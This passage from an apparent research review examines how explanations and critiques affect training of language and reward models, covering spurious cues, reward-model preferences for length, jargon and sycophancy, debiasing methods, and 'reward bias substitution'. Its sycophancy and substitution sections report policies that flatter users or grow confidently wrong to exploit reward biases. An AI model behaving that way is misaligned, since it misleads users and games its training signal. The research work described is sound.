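Ludan and colleagues also tested weaker cues by adding examples that broke the pattern. The table shows how explanations changed accuracy on sentence pairs, in percentage points, for different correlations between the cluster cue and the label.

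| Correlation | Change with 1,000 examples | Change with 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | +5.8 | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | +18.4 | +28.8 |

Explanations helped at correlations of 0.8 and above, but not below that. Much of the benefit at 1.0 would therefore disappear if a modest share of the training examples broke the pattern. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), which tests newer models, also varies the share of training data with the planted feature, from 10% to 90%, in tasks that include mathematics and answering questions about a document.

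### What the explanation contains

Explanations did not make the classifier of offensive posts more accurate against one further cue, an "@" sign that appeared in every offensive training post and in no others. Accuracy on ordinary posts was 42.6% with labels alone and 38.3% with explanations. Ludan and colleagues suggest that this cue is unusually easy to learn because the model only has to detect one character.

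The wording of the explanations may also be part of the problem. A typical explanation for an offensive post is that it implies women are not competent. For an inoffensive post, it is that the post does not imply anything offensive. This fits every inoffensive post, so a model that relies on the "@" sign can predict it perfectly. Vague critiques have the same weakness, as do some explanations of false claims. One fine-tuned model correctly rejected the claim that the kidney circulates blood by writing that the heart does so, but it rejected a claim about the economist Alan Greenspan by calling it "more of an outlandish statement".

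Ross, Peters and Marasović compared explanations in which annotators of the common-sense questions had written why the right option is right, why each wrong option is wrong, or both. If the question was where to get a dog, they could write that pet stores sell animals, or that dogs found in a park are strays. With 1,000 training questions, explanations of the right option raised BART-large's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points. Explanations of the wrong options lowered it by 3.7 points, and explanations of both lowered it by 1.7.

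The explanations of wrong options were about twice as long, but cutting them to the same maximum length did not make them helpful. The researchers suggest that an explanation's usefulness depends on how closely it relates to the right answer. The pattern was similar for T5-large, except that explaining both kinds of option also helped. For GPT-2-medium, all three kinds of explanation helped slightly. These results do not show that models cannot learn from criticism of wrong answers. The models had to produce the right option and then write about the others, whereas a model that compares two responses is given both and has to judge the faults of each.

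### Agents that predict explanations

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that the content of an explanation can determine which rule a model learns. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents to choose the odd one out of four objects in a simulated room. In one experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the same reward by following a rule based on any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which rule it had learned.

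Some agents also learned to predict explanations, which a program generated from templates. All the explanations referred to the same property out of the three. A separate output produced the text from the same internal memory that the agent used to choose its actions, and the agent needed no explanations after training. This is closer to the label-first order than to the explanation-first order, because the text was never an input to the choice of action.

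Without explanations, the agents chose the object with the unique colour in 55% of tests, the unique shape in 24% and the unique texture in 15%. After training with explanations about colour, they chose by colour in 96% of tests. With explanations about shape, they chose by shape in 88%, and with explanations about texture, they chose by texture in 86%. The rewards were the same in all cases, so only the property named in the explanations can account for the difference. That makes the comparison stronger than one with random explanations, although each figure comes from only three training runs.

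It worked because the right object's colour varied independently of its shape, even though the object was always unique in all three respects. The agent therefore had to represent colour to predict that an explanation would mention red. An explanation consisting only of "this object is unique" would not have distinguished between the three rules.

Lampinen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the benefit in related tasks:

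- Irrelevant explanations, drawn at random from all the possible ones, were no better than none.
- Explanations that were true of the room but ignored what the agent had just done led to much slower learning in the basic task and did not help at all in a harder one.
- Learning to reconstruct the image, which gives the agent far more information to predict, was not enough without explanations.
- Giving the agent explanations as input did not help, and it reduced the benefit when the agent also had to predict them, probably because the agent could simply copy them.

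The harder task required agents to experiment. In three practice trials, they could use a wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which property earned the reward before a final trial. In the difficult version, agents that had learned to predict explanations succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 25% for the others.

The agents had two advantages over the language models in Ross, Peters and Marasović's experiment. Their explanations consistently named the one property that was supposed to matter, whereas an e-SNLI explanation describes a particular pair and does not indicate that the word "nobody" should be ignored. The agents also started untrained, so predicting explanations could largely determine what they represented. A pretrained language model already represents both the relevant and the spurious features, and learning to write about the relevant ones does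 not necessarily change which ones it uses to predict the label.

### When an explanation adds information

By early 2021, several research groups had trained language models to predict written explanations without improving the models' accuracy. Hase and Bansal call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on how well it does the task. They suggest that in some cases people may be unable to add anything to what a model has already learned or could work out from the examples.

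To find out when explanations do add something, they made an artificial task in which the label of a sequence of 20 integers depends on which of two numbers appears more often. For example, a sequence might be positive if it contains more 80s than 40s. A code at the start of the sequence determines which two numbers to compare, and the explanation lists the relevant numbers for that code. The model searched the explanations in the training data and received the ones that seemed most relevant as extra input, instead of predicting explanations itself.

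The training set normally had 5,000 sequences. When these involved only a few rules, the model inferred the rules from the labels and was as accurate as if it had been told them. With 500 rules and ten sequences for each, it reached only 62% accuracy without explanations but over 98% with them. Ten times as many labelled sequences raised the accuracy without explanations to 87%. Explanations therefore improved accuracy more than a tenfold increase in data did, but only when each rule had too few examples for the model to infer it.

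The explanations also had to be relevant to other examples. When Hase and Bansal removed the code that let the model match a new sequence to the right explanations, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.

Naming the right feature did not make the model use it. In one experiment, a second pair of numbers gave the same answer as the relevant pair throughout training, but in only half the test cases. Test accuracy was about 75%, even when the explanation contained only the relevant pair. A model would get this score by answering "positive" whenever either pair points that way, because it would be right in every case where the pairs agree and in half the rest. Explanations with only the relevant pair also failed when the other pair was uninformative in training. Hase and Bansal point out that a person would read the two numbers as an instruction to count them, while the model received only two more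 numbers at the end of a sequence. By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues' agents had to predict the name of a property from what they saw, which tied the word to the property.

Finding and adding explanations did not improve accuracy on three real datasets, including e-SNLI. Hase and Bansal conclude that these datasets do not meet at least one of the conditions that made the method work on their artificial task.

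Critiques are also likely to have limited relevance to other examples. The critique "B gives the wrong date for the treaty" supplies a fact that the model may lack, but it helps only with other responses about that treaty. "The error matters more than B's friendlier tone" applies to many more comparisons, and a model cannot look it up, because it concerns what the annotators value.

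## Length, style and sycophancy in current reward models

Critiques can correct a reward model only if annotators disagree with its preferences and make that clear in their critiques. The usefulness of critiques therefore depends partly on how strongly current reward models favour length, style and flattery, and on whether people share those preferences.

### The same pairs for people and models

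The five features in Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both responses in a pair are rewrites, any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs, whose questions were about research on language processing.

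They compared these judgements with the scores of four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public preference dataset. Overall, the models preferred the version with the added feature more than 60% of the time. The models chose the longer response 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. They chose the response with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. The models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did.

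For structure and sycophancy, the models' overall preference was no stronger than people's. The models preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so at about the same rate. (The printed instruction for producing the unstructured version is to remove flattery, not lists. This is probably a copying error, but it leaves some doubt about these pairs.) People chose the more sycophantic response about half the time, and the models chose it slightly less often. The average correlations given earlier (−0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model) do not show these two exceptions.

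Three general-purpose language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) were much more sycophantic, choosing the agreeable version 75–85% of the time. Newer models may do better, but this is a reason to be cautious about preference labels and critiques written by language models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of individual pairs. This number is harder to interpret, because the annotators often disagreed with each other. On a measure that gives a unanimous vote 1 and a two-to-one vote 2/3, the annotators scored 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. Three people choosing at random would score 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes declared a tie. So even a model with exactly the average human preference would disagree with many of these majority votes. The overall shares, such as 34%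 for the longer response, are more dependable.

### Counterfactual training pairs

To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response and kept the same preferred response. They further trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary comparisons mixed in. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the second column.

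| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people chose the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The whole drop in disagreement came from jargon and vagueness. For the other three features, disagreement rose by an average of 1.7 points, well within the margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

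The two-feature reward model from earlier shows how such pairs can overcorrect. It started with weights a = 1 for quality and b = 1 for length. In each new pair, the winner is 1 higher in quality and 1 shorter, so the score difference is a − b, which is zero at first. Training on these pairs raises a and lowers b by equal amounts. At (2, 0) the model ignores length, as intended, and gives the winner a probability of 0.88. But the better response is also shorter in every new pair, so raising a and lowering b further still reduces the loss. At (2.5, −0.5) the probability is 0.95, and the model now picks the longer of two equally good responses only 38% of the time. Adding the original pairs back would not prevent this, because their score difference, a + b, is still 2.

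Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, construct two sets of response pairs, one with similar content but different lengths and one with similar lengths but different content. In the example, the preference between two responses of equal length depends only on a. If people pick the better response in such pairs 88% of the time, a must be 2, and it then follows from the original pairs that b is zero. Kim, Oh and Lee report that the method reduces length bias and makes the trained policy more concise.

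### Which biases a simple correction removes

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four at or near the top of current rankings and one older model based on DeBERTa. To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A good reward model should prefer both correct answers to the incorrect one.

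The DeBERTa model was at chance when the answers had normal lengths but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models, by contrast, were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The direction of the bias also depends on the material. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, one of the newer models still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a correlation of 0.27.

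All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and they preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

The correction works on the vector h that a reward model computes just before it produces its score. Fein and colleagues averaged this vector over padded answers and over concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that direction from every response:

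h′ = h − (p · h) p

The method needs no retraining. It significantly reduced the biases for length and uncertainty, and in some models it also reduced a preference for answers in certain positions in a list. With the length correction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the correction raised average accuracy only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

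The same treatment did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63 | 60 |
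| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43 | 84 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31 | 89 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24 | 96 |

The ideal figures are 0 and 100. The right-hand column also helps to interpret the other. The DeBERTa model abandoned a right answer 40% of the time when the user had suggested that answer, so many of its errors must come from something other than agreement, perhaps from the change in the prompt. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never did this, yet it followed the user's wrong suggestions 58% of the time, which is much clearer evidence of sycophancy.

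When removing a direction for agreement reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. A user's suggestion is sometimes useful evidence, and the models seem to represent useful and harmful agreement along much the same direction. The correction also assumes a single direction, which does not suit the last bias in the study, a tendency to reward or penalise text typical of particular language models. Its correlation with the reward averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models.

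### Corrections that move the errors

A correction for a feature such as length can look successful because the test contains mainly cases where that feature misleads. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, shows this by separating easy pairs, in which the better response has the more elaborate style, from hard pairs, in which the worse one does. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three corrections for a reward model called FsfairX. The first subtracts a fixed amount per character. The second, length calibration, estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts the estimate. The third, the paper's own method, finds neurons whose activity correlates with length, bold text, exclamation marks and two other features, and fixes them at their median values. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

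| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Length calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Calibration raised accuracy on hard pairs by 30 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 29, and overall accuracy did not improve. The corrected model now does better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which means it favours the plainer response. Shinoda and colleagues say their own method avoids this trade-off. For FsfairX, it does so by changing very little, although they report better results from using the corrected scores to train language models.

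Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, tested five reward models on human-labelled pairs chosen so that style conflicts with people's preference. Before correction, the models picked the preferred response in only 20% to 51% of these pairs, which shows that style can override what people value. Editing the final scoring layer to reduce the influence of several features raised accuracy by an average of 18 points, slightly more than editing it for the single most influential feature. These gains are harder to judge because, as on VQA-CP, a model that has learned to penalise style will also improve on a test made up of such conflicts. However, Liu and colleagues also report that policies trained with the edited rewards were less verbose and less sycophantic, while a separate language model judged the quality to be about the same.

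### Bias substitution

Removing one bias from the reward, even cleanly, can make the policy worse, because the policy may exploit another unwanted feature instead. This is called *reward bias substitution*.

Suppose a reward model's score is quality + length + 1.5 × confidence. A correct but hedged answer with quality 1, length 1 and confidence 0 scores 2. A short, confident and wrong answer with quality 0, length 0 and confidence 1 scores 1.5. Removing the length term changes the scores to 1 and 1.5, so the wrong answer scores higher. With β = 1, training on the original reward multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 1.65, while training on the corrected reward multiplies them by 0.61. The preference for length had masked the preference for confidence because hedging makes answers longer.

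*Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment with this pattern. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with one of the strongest reward models from Fein and colleagues' study, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

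The penalty clearly caused the harm, but misplaced confidence may not account for all of it. Confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, and shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning. Accuracy did not change on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is only a letter.

Ordinary tests of reward models would not reveal this problem. The researchers prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known. The proof varies only the policy's starting point and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test responses the same. The test scores are therefore identical, but training improves the policy from some starting points and harms it from others, because the policy may end up producing responses unlike those in the test.

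They also re-examined the length calibration that Shinoda and colleagues tested. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models ended up penalising length. For three of them, this penalty was stronger than their original bias for or against length. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward to select responses or train a policy, starting from at least two different models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy each time.

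Length and sycophancy can also be linked. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore encourage siding with the user, although it did not measurably do so in the training experiment. Annotators who often criticise wordiness could have a similar effect, so an evaluation of critiques should also measure features that the critiques rarely mention.

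### Biases already in the labels

The reward models preferred padding, jargon and vagueness much more strongly than people did, which suggests a learner-side shortcut. The training labels seem partly responsible for the preference for jargon. When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, that response won 54% of the time, although people usually rejected jargon when it was the only difference. Length and vagueness had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the counterfactual pairs, so the labels did not obviously favour either feature.

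GPT-4o was told to make the answers longer and change nothing else, but a naturally longer answer often contains more information. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that annotators are usually told to prefer the more informative response, which tends to be longer. Even if every label is correct, the labels can therefore teach a model to favour length. They train the reward model to carry as little information as possible about the unwanted feature, but if length is partly a sign of useful detail, this may discard some of what people value.

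Structure is different because people preferred it as strongly as the models did. If developers think chatbots use too many lists, they cannot expect annotators' labels to correct this, and their critiques probably won't either.

Sycophancy can also come from the labels. As mentioned earlier, human preference data favour responses that match the user's views (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The same study found that optimising a policy against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of bias in labels written by a language model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, they turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 separately scored behaviours, of which they used 89. Three language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored a set of responses on every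 item used, then ranked the same responses with the constitution as a guide. For each model, the researchers fitted a reward equal to a weighted sum of the item scores, choosing the weights that best predicted the rankings.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. For Gemma, more sycophantic responses ranked higher, other things being equal. Sycophancy was one of 89 related items, so its positive weight may partly reflect a quality the rubric misses, such as warmth. Still, the differing weights show that the same written principles can produce labels with different biases.

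A developer can change the weight because it is a visible number. Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty for sycophancy, selected the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and fine-tuned the language models on these responses. They then asked the models to rate the same text on a five-point scale after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shrank as the penalty increased, for all three models. This also held for arguments, although training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions.

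The remedy can work even when the labels are biased. If annotators favour agreement with the user, a developer can still set the weight for agreement in the rubric to zero or below. But someone must know beforehand that agreement is a problem, and the grader must be able to detect it. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of the remaining sycophancy to grading errors.

Another experiment added gender bias to the labels of a job-recommendation task. Policies trained with ordinary reward models reproduced the bias, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric has an item for treating men and women differently but none that records which group benefits, so it cannot directly reward stereotypical recommendations. Both experiments selected responses from a fixed set. Under stronger optimisation, in which the policy generates new responses to raise its score, it might substitute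 other behaviours that the rubric does not cover.

### What annotators give as reasons

If annotators knew what had influenced them and reported it, critiques would at least reveal their biases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected preferences with written justifications, then used a language model to check each justification for 24 factors that Sharma and colleagues had used to study what influences preferences. It found that 90.1% of the justifications mentioned factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% factors related to sycophancy, although earlier studies had found that both influence judgements substantially.

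*HelpSteer2-Preference* interprets the low figures as a sign that its instructions to focus on substance worked. They may have, but annotators who had absorbed those instructions would also give substantive reasons for choices that style had influenced. The categories allow for this because one question put to the language model is whether a justification discusses "correctness or completeness", and an annotator drawn to the longer answer can sincerely call it more complete.

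Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who described the stocking experiment in 1977, argued that people often don't know what actually moved them to make a choice, so they explain it using common ideas about what would be a good reason. Completeness is a good reason for preferring an answer, so we would expect annotators to mention it more readily than length or agreement with the user, whether or not they were biased.

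Comparing people's stated reasons with a known cause of their choices would be more informative. Bharadwaj and colleagues knew the main difference between the responses in each counterfactual pair and asked people to justify every choice in writing, but they report no analysis of these justifications. If people who chose the flattering version mostly praised its accuracy or clarity, that would be direct evidence of rationalisation.

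The reasons annotators give also depend on whether they are asked to rate one response or compare two. In a small set of examples in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators who rated a single response usually just noted that it had followed the instruction. Those who compared two wrote longer explanations that pointed to differences, for instance that one was "a bit unnatural". Comparisons therefore seem likely to yield more specific critiques. But they do not make sycophancy easy to see, because a response that agrees with the user may reflect an honest judgement. Gaebler and colleagues' grader had to compare each response with new ones written without the user's opinion in the prompt, and annotators normally don't have these.

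A truthful critique can also support a shortcut. In the original training pairs of the two-feature example, suppose the annotators explain each choice with "A is more thorough." If length is the property that best matches "thorough" in the model's representation, the strong reading of this critique puts all the weight on length and gives (0, 2). On the new pair from earlier, where the better response is 2 units shorter, the probability of choosing it falls to 0.02, from 0.27 with the (1, 1) weights the model learned from labels alone. Even the weak reading, which requires only that b be positive, rules out the correct rule, (2, 0).

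Shinoda and colleagues give an example of such a pair, in which two responses explain why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, uses bold text and exclamation marks, and attributes the change to an invented "autumn hormone". The other is short and correct. FsfairX scores the long one slightly higher, and an annotator who did not know the chemistry might well prefer it too, as the more thorough answer.

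Annotators who call a response "more thorough" may not be confusing length with quality. When padding was the main difference, people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the shorter response about two thirds of the time. But in ordinary pairs, the phrase "more thorough" goes with length almost as reliably as the labels do, so a model that relies on length can predict it. An explanation such as "A lists the drug's interactions with alcohol, which B leaves out" is harder to predict from length.

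## Scalar reward models given critiques

A scalar reward model can either take a critique as extra input or learn to write one before it scores a response. Two papers from 2025 test these designs, both using critiques written by language models. Such critiques are cheap, but they contain a language model's assessments instead of the annotators' reasons.

### Critiques as extra input

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, start from the worry that reward models quickly overfit to superficial features. In their method, a language model (the critic) reads a prompt and one response, and writes a short paragraph on how helpful and correct the response is. It sees neither the other response nor the human label. The researchers append each critique to its response and train the reward model on the preference labels. If x is the prompt, y⁺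 and y⁻ the preferred and rejected responses, and c⁺ and c⁻ their critiques, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻) − m)

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a margin m, which is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. The critic must also comment on every response that the reward model scores after training.

Ye and colleagues trained on 5,000 human-labelled conversations and compared six critics, of which GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest. They started from three models: LLaMA 2 7B, the base version of Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command, and Command R, which Cohere made by training that base model further, partly on preference data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the four parts of RewardBench and on PandaLM, a set of 762 human-labelled pairs. In Chat Hard, one of the RewardBench parts, the worse response has superficially appealing qualities.

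| Starting model, critiques | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, none | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, GPT-4 | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 | 42.1 |
| Command base, none | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 36.8 |
| Command base, GPT-4 | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 | 50.7 |
| Command R, none | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 | 63.4 |
| Command R, GPT-4 | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 51.3 |

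GPT-4's critiques raised every score for the first two models. With the four RewardBench categories weighted equally, the gains are 8 and 12 points, although the paper's text gives 16 and 14. For Command R, five of the six critics lowered the RewardBench average, and all six lowered accuracy on PandaLM. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on preferences has less to gain, but this does not explain a loss of 12 points.

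Critiques helped most when labels were scarce. With critiques from Command R+, a larger model, the benefit was greatest between 5,000 and 50,000 training pairs and had mostly disappeared by 200,000. Training on 5,000 pairs with Command R+ critiques worked about as well as training on 90,000 pairs without critiques, and 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 critiques worked better than 200,000 without. The paper's claim that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs comes from this last comparison.

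That exchange rate overstates what the reward model learned, because GPT-4 also commented on every test response. The same version of GPT-4 scores 86% on RewardBench when it judges the responses itself, while the best reward model that read its critiques averaged 70%. Much of the improvement could therefore be GPT-4's judgement, passed on imperfectly. Ye and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking Command R+ to score the responses directly. It got only 7% of the Reasoning pairs right, but it often gave both responses the same score, which counted as an error. The Chat Hard results are better evidence for their method. The reward model built on Command R reached 82.5% there with GPT-4's critiques, compared with 73.9% without critiques and 74.3% for GPT-4 as a judge.

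### Learning to write the critique

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a separate critic. Its method, Critic-RM, adds a scoring output to Llama 3.1 70B and keeps the text output, so one model can write a critique and then score the response.

For every response in the labelled pairs, the model first writes ten critiques, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a pair only if the preferred response has the higher average score. The model then refines the remaining critiques, either by summarising them or by grading them and keeping the best two. Training combines two losses:

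L = λ ℓ_c + (1 − λ) ℓ_r

Here ℓ_c is the negative log-probability of the retained critiques, averaged for each response and summed over the two. The preference loss ℓ_r is the one Ye and colleagues use, without the margin. During the first of two passes through the data, λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because a model benefits from seeing varied critiques repeatedly but tends to overfit if it trains on preference labels for more than one pass. Keeping λ constant, or training on preferences first, gave worse results.

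The table compares models trained on the same preference data. Yu and colleagues also re-ran Ye and colleagues' method.

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 98.3 | 74.5 | 83.8 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| Critiques as input (Ye and colleagues) | 97.6 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 87.3 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
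| Critic-RM, best two critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 90.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.7% to 7.3% is relative and mixes two baselines. The upper part of the range comes from a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model used as a judge. Critic-RM gained 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points over the model trained on labels alone. On CrossEval, a test unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 70.1% to between 73.0% and 74.7%. Critic-RM outperformed the ordinary reward model on RewardBench with only a tenth of the labelled data.

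More than half of the RewardBench gain came from Safety, where the instructions for writing critiques may have helped. Under those instructions, the better response should neither answer a harmful request nor refuse a harmless one, which is close to what the Safety section tests. The ordinary reward model received no such instructions.

### Accuracy or shortcuts

Neither paper measures how much a reward model relies on length or sycophancy. Both report mainly benchmark accuracy, and Chat Hard is the only part of their main results that relates to style.

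A high score on Chat Hard is weak evidence that a model ignores style. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, one of the leading models Ye and colleagues list for comparison, scores 85.7% there, higher than any model in the two tables above. But *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model scores 43.1%, worse than chance, on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favours the worse response.

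The effect of data size is more suggestive. As Ye and colleagues enlarged the training set, accuracy on Chat Hard fell, though less with critiques. Accuracy on the ordinary Chat pairs rose from below chance to 91% by 10,000 examples. We would expect this pattern if more preference labels taught the models to favour polished responses and critiques partly counteracted that. Confirming this explanation would require counterfactual pairs.

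Yu and colleagues tested one spurious feature directly. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, people wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, and the correct and incorrect solutions marked the final answer differently. When the researchers gave the incorrect solutions the same format as the correct ones, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the accuracy of the two versions of Critic-RM fell by only 0.7 and 0.4 points. This suggests that critiques made the score less dependent on format. A harder test would have swapped the formats, so that a model relying on format would choose the incorrect solution rather than just lose the cue.

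Neither paper includes a random-explanation control. Critiques from Ye and colleagues' weakest critic, LLaMA 2 7B Chat, lowered the smallest reward model's RewardBench average by about 3 points, so adding any critique at all is not enough. The control matters more for Critic-RM, which trains for an extra pass on writing critiques before it learns any preferences, because that extra training might help regardless of what the critiques contain.

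*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) includes such a control for a different task, training a model to correct answers. It compares relevant critiques, critiques of unrelated problems, and a fixed sentence saying the answer is wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three versions scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7%. But the base model already scored 85.3%, so this benchmark could not have shown a difference.

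### The critic's own preferences

Adding a critique to the input can reduce a reward model's reliance on a shortcut even if the loss does not penalise it. In the two-feature example, suppose the model also receives a third number, how favourable the critique is, with weight d. In every training pair the better response is 1 higher on all three features, so fitting the labels now requires a + b + d = 2. If the weights start at zero, training sets each to 2/3, so length has a third of the total influence instead of half.

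In the new pair, the better response is 1 higher in quality but 2 shorter, and without a critique the reward model chooses it with probability 0.27. If the critique favours the better response by 1, the two scores are equal and the probability rises to 0.5. If the critic prefers length and favours the other response by 1, the probability falls to 0.21, so the reward model does worse with a biased critic than with none.

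Ye and colleagues give an example where this could happen. Asked to brainstorm uses for a paperclip, a chatbot gave a two-sentence answer that the annotator preferred to the alternative. GPT-4's critique called it a "brief overview" that lacked depth, and Mixtral's called for an explanation of how to mark a page with a paperclip. Command R+ praised the same answer for being concise. One example is little evidence of how often critics ask for more length, but it shows how a critic's preferences can enter the score. The risk is better documented for sycophancy, which the language-model judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study strongly favoured.

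Critic-RM's filter removes critiques that conflict with the human label by discarding the whole pair, which loses the pairs in which the label could have corrected the critic. Suppose annotators preferred the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, and a critic biased towards length agrees with them in 80% of those and in half of the other 40. The filter keeps 48 pairs in which the longer response was preferred and 20 in which the shorter one was. The longer response is now preferred in 71% of pairs instead of 60%, so the filter has strengthened the preference for length. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that poor critiques could amplify biases in the data, but did not measure this.

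Srivastava and colleagues use a language model's reasons to create training pairs, rather than adding them to the reward model's input. They create some pairs that differ in a quality the language model identified as important, and others that differ only in other respects, which they label as ties. In the two-feature example, a tie between equally good responses of different lengths pushes b towards zero. The language model still determines what counts as important, but the reward model needs no critic once trained.

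### Human critiques as yes/no questions

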